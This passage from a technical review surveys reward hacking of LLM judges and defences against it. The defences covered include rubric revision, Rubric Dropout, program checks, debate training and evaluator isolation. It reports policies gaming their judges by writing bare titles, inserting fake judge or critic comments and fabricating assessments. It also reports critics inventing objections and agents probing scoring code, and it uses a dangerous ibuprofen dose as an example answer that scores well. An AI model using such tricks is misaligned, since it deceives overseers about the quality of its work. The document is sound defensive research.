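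The practitioners also disagreed with each other. When a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to include the name without the hash sign. Someone therefore has to decide whose reading becomes the standard.

### Revising the rubric during training

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, give the job of revising to a second language model. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization, works like this:

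1. The policy trains on the judge's scores for a set number of batches.
2. The second model, called the reviser here, receives a random sample of recent outputs with their tasks, the judge's scores and the current rubric.
3. For each output, the reviser checks whether the score was deserved, looks for loopholes and writes an improved rubric. It can add criteria or examples and extend the scale.
4. The reviser merges these rubrics into one, which the judge uses until the next revision.

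In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to write essays, and the reviser changed the rubric 40 times, once every ten batches. At one point the policy responded to an essay task with a statement that it was ready and a request for the instruction. The judge gave this response 3 out of 5. The reviser flagged the missing essay and proposed a rubric with a length requirement and a 10-point scale.

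Kim and colleagues compared this method with training on fixed rubrics. GPT-4o chose the better essay in thousands of pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Rubric during training | Judge with 32 billion parameters | Judge with 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Revised by a 72-billion-parameter model | 1168 | 1244 |
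| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, short starting rubric | 984 | 1111 |
| Fixed, optimised automatically beforehand | 970 | 1050 |
| No training | 794 | 889 |

The leads of 84 and 133 points over the best fixed rubric correspond to winning about 62% and 68% of comparisons. The rating of 706 comes from a run that collapsed. The policy learned to write only a title, which the judge often scored 4 or 5 out of 5, and two repeats of the run also failed. The policies trained with revised rubrics went through similar phases, writing bare titles, very short answers or answers in Chinese, but they recovered. So revision didn't prevent hacking in these runs, but it seems to have stopped hacks from becoming permanent.

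All of these ratings depend on GPT-4o's preferences, but two other tasks had known answers. On ethical dilemmas, the policy's verdicts matched the majority view in 68.6% of cases with a revised rubric and 63.8% with the fixed starting rubric. On competition mathematics, the policy answered 50.4% of problems correctly with the revised rubric and 49.3% with the best fixed one. In a fourth task, summarising US bills, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on the automatically optimised fixed rubric.

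When the researchers graded the same essays with successive versions of the rubric, later versions generally produced lower scores, so the rubric hadn't become more lenient. But its criteria had changed. The starting rubric focused on discourse, meaning how the parts of a text fit together. The final one gave points for historical analysis and for analysing impact, although some of the tasks could ask for a story. The final rubric for summaries listed details that a good summary should include, and one of them was a ban on certifying election results without counting provisional ballots. That detail presumably came from a single bill in the reviser's sample, but the judge then had to apply it to every other bill.

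Kim and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for revision. If a judge gives the same label to outputs of different quality, the policy can learn only from their average:

R(o) = average of r(s) over all outputs s with label o

where r(s) is an output's true quality and R(o) is the reward for the label. If two ibuprofen answers worth 0.2 and 0.8 both count as "fair", the policy treats each as worth 0.5. Splitting "fair" into two labels would let it tell them apart. However, the argument assumes that every new label is a subdivision of an old one, so that revision only adds distinctions and never blurs or reverses any. A model that freely rewrites a rubric may do either, so the theory assumes away the drift that critics worry about.

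The starting rubric was only a few lines long, so the gains might come from a more detailed rubric and not from changing it during training. Two later studies tested this by using the final rubric throughout training.

### Changing how the criteria count

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises everything that turns an output into a reward, including the criteria, the way the judge scores each one and the rule for combining the scores. Every five training steps, a language-model agent studies recent outputs and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several changes. The system then scores the same saved outputs under the current version and each proposed one. It adopts a change only if the change corrects the targeted failures, leaves the rewards of sound outputs unchanged and still separates good answers from worse ones to the same question.

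A new criterion may not stop a hack if the rule for combining criteria gives it too little weight. Suppose the developer adds "recommends a safe dose" to the ibuprofen rubric, with a weight of 2. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose but meets the other three criteria still scores 10/12, or 0.83. Giving such an answer 0 would remove the incentive, but this changes how the score is calculated as well as what the rubric lists.

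The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on writing and role-play. Quality in the table is the average score from three LLM judges, and the hacking rate counts patterns that the researchers defined before comparing the methods.

| Training | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking rate | Role-play: quality | Role-play: hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
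| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Rubrics derived from comparing answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Changing the criteria was not enough to prevent hacking. Compared with fixed rubrics, the two methods in the table that only adapt their rubrics reduced hacking in writing but increased it in role-play. EvoRS had the lowest rates and the highest quality on both tasks, although its lead in writing was only about half a point.

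Li, Chen and colleagues then trained with the final version of the EvoRS reward system from the start. Role-play quality dropped from 65.7 to 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's score, while writing quality dropped by only 0.7 points. A reward system that has adapted to an experienced policy may therefore be poorly suited to training a new one, perhaps because an untrained policy fails most of the system's checks.

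When EvoRS could revise only the criteria, role-play quality reached just 61.2. This suggests that much of the benefit came from changing how the judge's verdicts were turned into rewards. The reported comparisons don't include the opposite variant, with frozen criteria and an evolving scoring procedure, which would be closer to the fixed-rubric design.

### Revising the wording but keeping the requirement

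Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, try to limit what a revision may change. They first measured how often judges credit answers that don't meet a criterion. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet one criterion, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

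Some of this credit comes from loose wording. One criterion required a health assistant to ask where the patient lived, because the schedule for check-ups depends on the region. If the criterion is worded as "considers the patient's location", an answer that merely mentions regional differences can pass. Rewording it as "asks for the patient's location" rules out that answer and keeps the requirement the same.

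Training runs in stages, and the rubric stays fixed within each stage. At the end of a stage, a language model uses the policy's answers to propose a clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. The new wording is accepted only if it improves the judge's agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that it keeps the requirement in the initial rubric. Comparing each revision with the initial rubric, rather than the latest version, should prevent small changes from adding up to a large one.

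The method adjusts weights too. Each criterion belongs to one of four classes, from "nice to have" to "must never happen", and each class has a base weight ω. Criteria of the same class and type share an adjustment τ:

weight = ω × exp(τ)

After each stage, τ changes by η(L − L̄), where L is how often the policy fails these criteria, L̄ is the average failure rate and η is the step size. If the policy fails to name the main risk 60% of the time, the average failure rate is 40% and η is 1, then τ rises by 0.2 and a weight of 5 becomes about 6.1. Fan and Yoon cap the adjustments and don't let a less important class overtake a more important one of the same type. Still, the weight rises because the policy often fails to name the risk, not because a doctor decided that the risk matters more.

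In tests on medical questions, the method beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge for all three models. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, came within 0.4 to 1.8 points, so a developer might get most of that gain without revising the rubric. The more informative results come from switching off parts of the method for the smaller of two Qwen3 models:

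| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Questions about dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Evidence checks with rubric and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Revised rubric and weights without evidence checks | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| Full method | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Under the evidence checks, the judge gives separate scores for whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it. Each criterion receives the lowest of its scores. An answer about ibuprofen that claims to have covered the main risk but never names it should therefore get no credit for that criterion.

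The version with evidence checks and a frozen rubric resembles the design with a fixed rubric and stricter scoring instructions, and it did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. This is only weak evidence against that design, because Fan and Yoon didn't optimise the checks to match labels, this version also included other changes to the training, and each result comes from a single run. Starting with the final rubric hardly helped, which agrees with the result from EvoRS.

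Even with the two checks, the system changed the wording or classification of 4,727 of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria (45%) during training. Physicians wrote the original criteria, but neither check requires their approval for changes.

### Finding defects before training

Some defects are visible before any policy trains on the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that language models wrote for questions the supplied evidence can't answer. One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. An honest answer would explain why nobody can derive a figure. But a rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest one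 scored 36.

In the full test, eleven models each wrote rubrics for the same 150 questions, and Claude Opus 5 tried to write dishonest answers that would score at least as well as honest ones. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the rate was at least 36% for every model. Rubrics based on an answer key that listed the permitted and prohibited claims failed on none of the 45. A good fixed rubric is therefore possible for these questions, but whoever writes it has to know which claims to prohibit.

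The failure rates depend heavily on which setup is used to identify dishonest answers. For one model's 45 rubrics, Qin and colleagues kept the answers and scores the same but changed the setup of the model that checks answers against the key. The failure rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the setup.

The answer keys needed revision too. The key for a question about vitamin D penalised only unjustified claims that the vitamin reduces mortality, so a confident "no" passed as honest even though the evidence was inconclusive. After seeing this answer, the researchers rewrote the key to penalise unjustified confidence in either direction. They then confirmed that the old answer failed under the new key, and ran a separate blind audit of that key. This is a useful kind of criteria drift, and the check on the old answer is easy to copy.

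*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such gaps. A language model tries to write an answer that satisfies the current rubric but has a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model repairs the rubric. The system accepts the repair if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model finds that the repair kept the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. For the ibuprofen question, the first model might well write the answer with the dangerous dose, and the repair would add a criterion about doses before training began.

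Judges using rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Without the instruction to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so the attacks helped beyond supplying extra answers to look at. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

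The repairs may still be too weak. All criteria have equal weight and a bad answer has to fail only one, so with ten criteria it could still score 0.9. The same language model also generates the attacks, makes the repairs and judges what counts as a defect, so the process can miss any mistake that this model doesn't detect. Another repair method, PReMISE, reduced the rate at which verified bad answers fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, with a small loss of reliability.

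### Numbered versions and outside approval

A fixed rubric can become outdated, as it did when a policy earned high marks for bare titles, but changing the rubric during training can introduce accidental requirements, like the rule about provisional ballots. That risk is greatest when nothing outside the training loop constrains the changes. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, for example, describes a system that freezes a small judge and trains a model to write the rubrics. The rubric writer earns a reward of 1 if its criteria lead the judge to rank two answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The ranked pairs come entirely from the policy's own outputs, without human labels, so no person has to agree with the resulting standard.

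A compromise is to treat the rubric like a published standard with numbered versions:

1. Version 1 stays fixed for a whole training run.
2. The developer collects outputs on which the judge disagrees with human labels, and outputs that people consider bad even though they earned full marks.
3. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change. People who are responsible for the standard but not for the policy's score approve or reject it.
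4. The developer updates the reference labels that the change affects, recalibrates the scoring instructions and regrades saved outputs under both versions.
5. Version 2 applies to the next run.

For the ibuprofen judge, a doctor might notice the dangerous dose, and version 2 could make a safe dose a condition for earning any points. The labels would also need updating, because graders following version 1 would have passed answers with the dangerous dose, and a judge calibrated to those labels would learn to ignore the new condition. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they see more work and then regrade the work they have already marked.

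Several parts of this scheme have some experimental support. Testing changes before adopting them seems to help. When Li, Chen and colleagues removed the option of rejecting every proposed change, role-play quality fell from 65.7 to 63.9 and writing quality by 0.2 points. Fan and Yoon also require a change to improve agreement on held-out answers, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a judge only when the new one does better against fixed labels. These systems revise the standard during a run and keep it fixed between revisions, so they don't show whether it is better to wait until the run ends.

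Kim and colleagues' study includes a comparison with something closer to human revision between runs. In earlier work, researchers had revised an essay rubric by hand over more than 60 training runs. They changed it when they saw the policy exploiting it and adjusted it to match human scores. Policies trained with automatic revision beat those trained on this rubric, winning the equivalent of 59% of comparisons with the larger judge and 70% with the smaller one. This counts against the compromise, and the automatic method also needed only one run. But GPT-4o decided the comparisons, and the researchers had tuned their rubric partly to human scores, so human readers might have ranked the essays differently.

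In both EvoRS and MetaRubric, the final rubric from one run was a poor starting point for a new run with an untrained model. If version 2 contains many criteria that only an advanced policy can meet, a developer may get better results by continuing from the previous policy than by starting again. A prohibition on dangerous doses is less likely to cause this problem, since even an untrained model can meet it.

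None of these experiments measures what approval by people outside the loop adds. As with edits to scoring instructions, approval could easily become a formality unless the approvers see both the new wording and which verdicts it would change. Their independence also matters, because someone whose bonus depends on the policy's score has a motive to relax "all" to "most" in the rubric.

Waiting for the next version also means that a hack noticed early in a long run could continue until the run ends. The developer shouldn't allow this just because the rubric is fixed until then. Stopping the run, approving a new version of the rubric and restarting from a checkpoint saved before the hack began would keep each version's scores separate and lose only the training since that checkpoint.

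## Which further safeguards reduce the exploitation that remains?

Revising a rubric fills gaps in its criteria, but the judge can still misapply the existing ones. A panel of judges, or a warning signal computed from the policy's own probabilities, can reveal this problem but not prevent it. Other safeguards keep the rubric's wording and try to make exploitation harder or less rewarding.

### Rewarding only some of the criteria at each step

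A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns reward every time. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested with a training judge and a gold judge, makes that reward less reliable. At each step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluations use the whole rubric.

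Suppose the ibuprofen policy writes two answers. The first warns of stomach bleeding in two sentences. The second adds "Seek help when appropriate", and the judge wrongly accepts this as saying when to see a doctor. The table shows what happens if one criterion drops out. (The real method wouldn't shorten a rubric that has only three criteria.)

| Criterion dropped | First answer | Second answer |
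|---|---|---|
| None | 7/10 = 0.70 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Stays brief | 5/8 = 0.63 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Names the main risk | 2/5 = 0.40 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

When dropout removes the criterion about when to see a doctor, neither the stock phrase nor honest advice scores anything for it. Dropout therefore doesn't raise the average reward for honest advice above that for the stock phrase, so any benefit has to come from the randomness.

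Yang and colleagues explain this with a formula. If each criterion drops out with probability f, every answer's expected lead over its group's average shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f. The variance of the lead differs between answers:

variance = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. Take two answers that each lead their group by 6 points under the full rubric. One gets the whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of six. With f = 0.5, both lead by 3 points on average, but the variance is 9 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second. The policy gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in many respects. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

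At a given step, the same criteria are dropped for every answer to a question. Otherwise, one answer could beat another just because its remaining criteria were easier.

The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained on medical and science questions and tested on separate sets of questions. The table gives averages late in training for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last column is the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the gold judge rejected.

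| Subject | Dropout rate | Gold score | Gap between judges | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 points | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 50.4% | 37.2 points | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 56.8% | 29.9 points | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 57.4% | 29.5 points | 29.5% |

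Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. The science policy without dropout fell 21.5 points from its best gold score, while the policies with dropout fell 18.0 and 16.4. Scores on the training questions stayed within 1.5 points of the baseline, so dropout wasn't simply slowing learning. The science policy held up best on demanding criteria. At the end, the version with dropout met 55.9% of the criteria asking for a comparison, while the version without it met 41.9%.

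The medical results are less convincing because nearly every figure comes from one training run, and scores can vary between runs. A policy with 4 billion parameters and 50% dropout scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in a second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The larger policy's gain of 1.9 points is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs. Raising the dropout rate to 60% lowered the larger policy's score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

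Repeated criteria weaken criterion dropout. One medical rubric has two criteria that reward stating that an elbow injury becomes very rare after age 7, the second requiring the statement under a particular heading. If one criterion drops out, the other still rewards the statement. At a dropout rate of f, the probability that all r copies of a requirement drop out together is fʳ, which is only 25% for two copies at a rate of 50%.

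Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording beforehand and removes each group as a whole, which raises the 25% to 50%. It improved the gold score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes. However, the largest gain comes from the second pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and in the first pair ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points. The grouping also misses some repetition. The elbow rubric has two criteria for the peak age of 2 to 3 years, but they ended up in different groups.

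Neither version helps when a trick satisfies every criterion. An answer about ibuprofen scores 1.0 if it claims to include a warning and medical advice but includes neither, no matter which criteria remain after dropout. Dropout also can't add a missing criterion about the dose. If the rubric did contain one, randomly dropping it would sometimes reward a dangerous answer. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but haven't tested this.

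### Program checks and restricted evidence

Confident wording can sway an LLM judge but not a program that compares two numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and use such programs wherever a criterion allows it. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. An LLM judge scores all other criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1.

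For a criterion about the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen, the model could copy the dose from the answer, and a program could compare it with the permitted maximum. A criterion such as "Says when to see a doctor" would still need a judge.

The model that copies the value from an answer can't see the correct value, because it might then fill in the right dose for an answer that gave none. Similarly, the judging model never sees the image, because it could work out the solution itself and credit an answer that doesn't state it.

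Yu and colleagues also rule out criteria that look checkable by a program but depend on a model's opinion. For example, a model could read an answer, decide that it describes a scene correctly and pass the value "true" to the program, which would then check that value rather than anything in the answer.

The method also limits how far strengths can make up for failures. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and an answer scores 0 overall if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If naming the main risk of ibuprofen were essential, brevity couldn't make up for leaving it out. A developer with a fixed rubric would have to keep this rule fixed too.

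The researchers tested the judge on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. They then removed the protections in turn. The last three columns show how often the judge gave undeserved credit.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All protections | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
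| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No evidence hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The protections made almost no difference on ordinary answers, where the judge without program checks was slightly more accurate. A developer who compared these versions on a typical calibration set would see no reason to add the protections. They help only with the kinds of bad answer that optimisation might produce. The reference labels came from several frontier models, so accuracy here means agreement with other models rather than with people.

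Even with every protection, answers written to fool the judge received undeserved credit 18.0% of the time. The rate was higher for criteria with a program check (21.4%) than for those left to the judge (13.7%). The program's exact comparison doesn't help if a misleading answer causes the model to copy out the wrong value.

The evidence from training is less direct. Yu and colleagues trained on three sets of questions and compared their method with a baseline that rewarded only the final answer. Average scores across 15 benchmarks were 76.4–77.4 with the baseline and 77.7–78.2 with their method. But the baseline didn't use an LLM judge that the policy could exploit, and their method also added detailed rubrics and a different way of combining scores. The gain therefore shows that the full method can improve scores, but not that hiding evidence prevents reward hacking during training.

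Hiding too much evidence can make a judge worse. Shahidi and colleagues' judge needed to see the engineers' code to recognise mistakes, but a judge that sees the image can fill in content missing from an answer. A developer has to decide which effect matters more for each criterion, and a good way to test that choice is to have the judge score answers with the required content removed.

### An opponent that argues against the answer

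A judge that overlooks a mistake may notice it when someone points it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used this idea to protect a weak judge from a stronger policy. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a language model's verdicts. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
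2. The same model, given a different prompt, acts as a critic and writes a short objection.
3. A weaker judge, which never changes during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The same model trains as both solver and critic, so the critic can adapt as the solver finds new tricks. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The baseline was the same training without a critic.

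| Measure | Solver alone | Solver with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the judge | Keeps rising as accuracy falls | Rises more moderately |
| Judge's correlation with the truth | Falls steadily | Stays stable for much longer |
| Highest accuracy on new problems | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy after the peak | Falls | Holds steady |

A policy trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate reached 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The lack of a later decline matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and training past the peak is much less risky if accuracy doesn't fall afterwards.

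When trained without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't learn to insert such comments, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

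Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A critic still helped, but less than before. Letting the solver respond to the objection raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with one objection. In early experiments with the normal judge, this extra round showed no benefit.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote long objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells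 and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

Instructions alone didn't make the critic honest. A prompt to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious mistakes led to the same combative behaviour as a prompt to argue against every solution, because the critic's reward depended on lowering the solver's reward. When the critic was instead rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

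Debate also makes training less efficient, because only half of each batch improved the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. All the problems were mathematical, each with one correct final answer. In medicine, a judge may find it harder to tell a false objection from a valid one.

Debate should work best where the judge can check an objection against the answer. For example, a critic could tell the ibuprofen judge that an answer refers to a warning it doesn't contain. The critic could also point out a dangerous dose, but a judge that applies only the three criteria would have to ignore that objection.

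### Rotating the judge's prompts

Another design choice is to vary the judge's prompt to stop a policy from adapting to one fixed wording. AgentTune, a software library described in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), draws a prompt at random for each call to the judge. The method appears to be untested. Lyngkhoi and colleagues list it as a built-in defence but do not measure its effect, and they intend the judge mainly for evaluation after training.

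Rotating the judge's prompts could help with mistakes that depend on their wording. For example, using the stricter prompt from *OPD Before RL* some of the time could have reduced the reward for self-praise. But rotation wouldn't have stopped the fake assessments that Liu and colleagues found, which fooled their gold judge under every prompt they tried.

Drawing a new prompt for every call also makes comparisons unfair. If the judge accepts an implied warning under one prompt but not under another, two identical answers in the same group could receive different rewards, and GRPO would reinforce one over the other. Using the same prompt for the whole group would avoid this, just as Rubric Dropout removes the same criteria from every answer. Each prompt would also need its own calibration, because adding a lax prompt to the rotation makes the judge more lenient on average.

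Another defence, from AgentTune, is to rank a batch of answers together instead of scoring each separately. However, in the closest experimental evidence, from Kenton and colleagues, the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions at once than when it saw one at a time.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Policies that act as agents can open files and run commands, so they may be able to read the judge's prompt or change the scoring code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, found that when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer of their cybersecurity test worked.

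Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, measured how access to the evaluator affects scores. In their system, EvoTrias, coding agents improve a program over many rounds. The agents can read a public description of the goal, the constraints and the meaning of each measure, but not the scoring code or its test cases. The evaluator returns only whether a program is valid, its score and some summary figures. Every agent's prompt forbids reading the evaluator, a separate program blocks attempts to open its files, and the evaluator runs as an isolated service where possible.

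In the experiment, EvoTrias and two versions of an agent system called CORAL produced programs that filter noise from signals. The systems worked with the evaluator's code either visible or hidden. The researchers then tested the programs on new signals of the same kinds and on unfamiliar kinds. Each score is the average of three runs.

| System | Evaluator's code | Original test | New signals, same kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
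|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Visible | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Hidden | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Visible | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Hidden | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Visible | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Hidden | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Seeing the evaluator's code raised the systems' original score by 0.093 on average, but the gain shrank to 0.052 on new signals of the same kinds and 0.009 on unfamiliar ones. Much of the improvement therefore came from fitting the visible test cases. Some of it was real, because systems can also learn from the code what the task rewards. On unfamiliar signals, the single CORAL agent still gained 0.066, while the other two systems each lost 0.020. Hiding an evaluator can remove useful guidance as well as opportunities to cheat.

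This experiment is only indirect evidence about LLM judges, because its evaluator was ordinary code. The closest equivalent for an LLM judge would be to give the policy's optimiser the rubric but hide the scoring instructions, the labelled examples and the code that reads the verdicts. The optimiser would then have the standard but not the details of how the judge applies it.

Even when the judge's text is hidden, a policy can learn the judge's biases from scores alone, and written feedback can reveal more. Returning only a score limits what the policy can learn, but it also removes the explanations that help prompt optimisers such as GEPA find good revisions.

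Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models improve programs. It recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see and checking that the model has changed only the code it may edit. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input to catch results that depend on chance. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer instead of calculating it. Finally, the guidance recommends testing the highest-scoring programs on held-out data. It doesn't report how well these checks work.

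If AlphaEvolve raises one part of a weighted score and neglects the others, Google Cloud recommends lowering that part's weight, possibly over two or three trial runs. This conflicts with keeping a rubric fixed, because changing a weight changes the standard. Such a change should need the same approval as any other revision.

A developer can run the policy and the LLM judge under separate accounts. The policy's account needs permission only to submit outputs and receive scores. The process that calibrates the judge needs to edit the scoring instructions, but it shouldn't be able to change the rubric or the reference labels. Comparing hashes of all these files before and after a run would reveal unauthorised edits, and program gates like Wahi's can reject a revised prompt that tells an agent to read them.

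### Matching safeguards to failures

The table includes the safeguards from earlier experiments because none of the newer ones reliably detects lax instructions or fills a gap in the rubric.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading fixed outputs with human labels | Lax instructions | Misses errors that the chosen outputs don't reveal |
| Rotating judge prompts | Lax instructions, if only some prompts are lax (untested) | Errors that the judge makes under every wording |
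| Rubric Dropout | Biased judge, when a shortcut satisfies only some criteria | Tricks that satisfy every criterion |
| Program checks and restricted evidence | Biased judge, and lax instructions for criteria with a definite value | Misleading answers, and criteria that need judgement |
| Debate training | Biased judge | A critic that misleads the judge |
| Judge panels | Biased judge | Errors that all the judges share |
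| Numbered revisions of the rubric | Incomplete rubric | Omissions that nobody has noticed |
| Isolation of the evaluator | Access to the evaluator | Biases that the policy can learn from scores |
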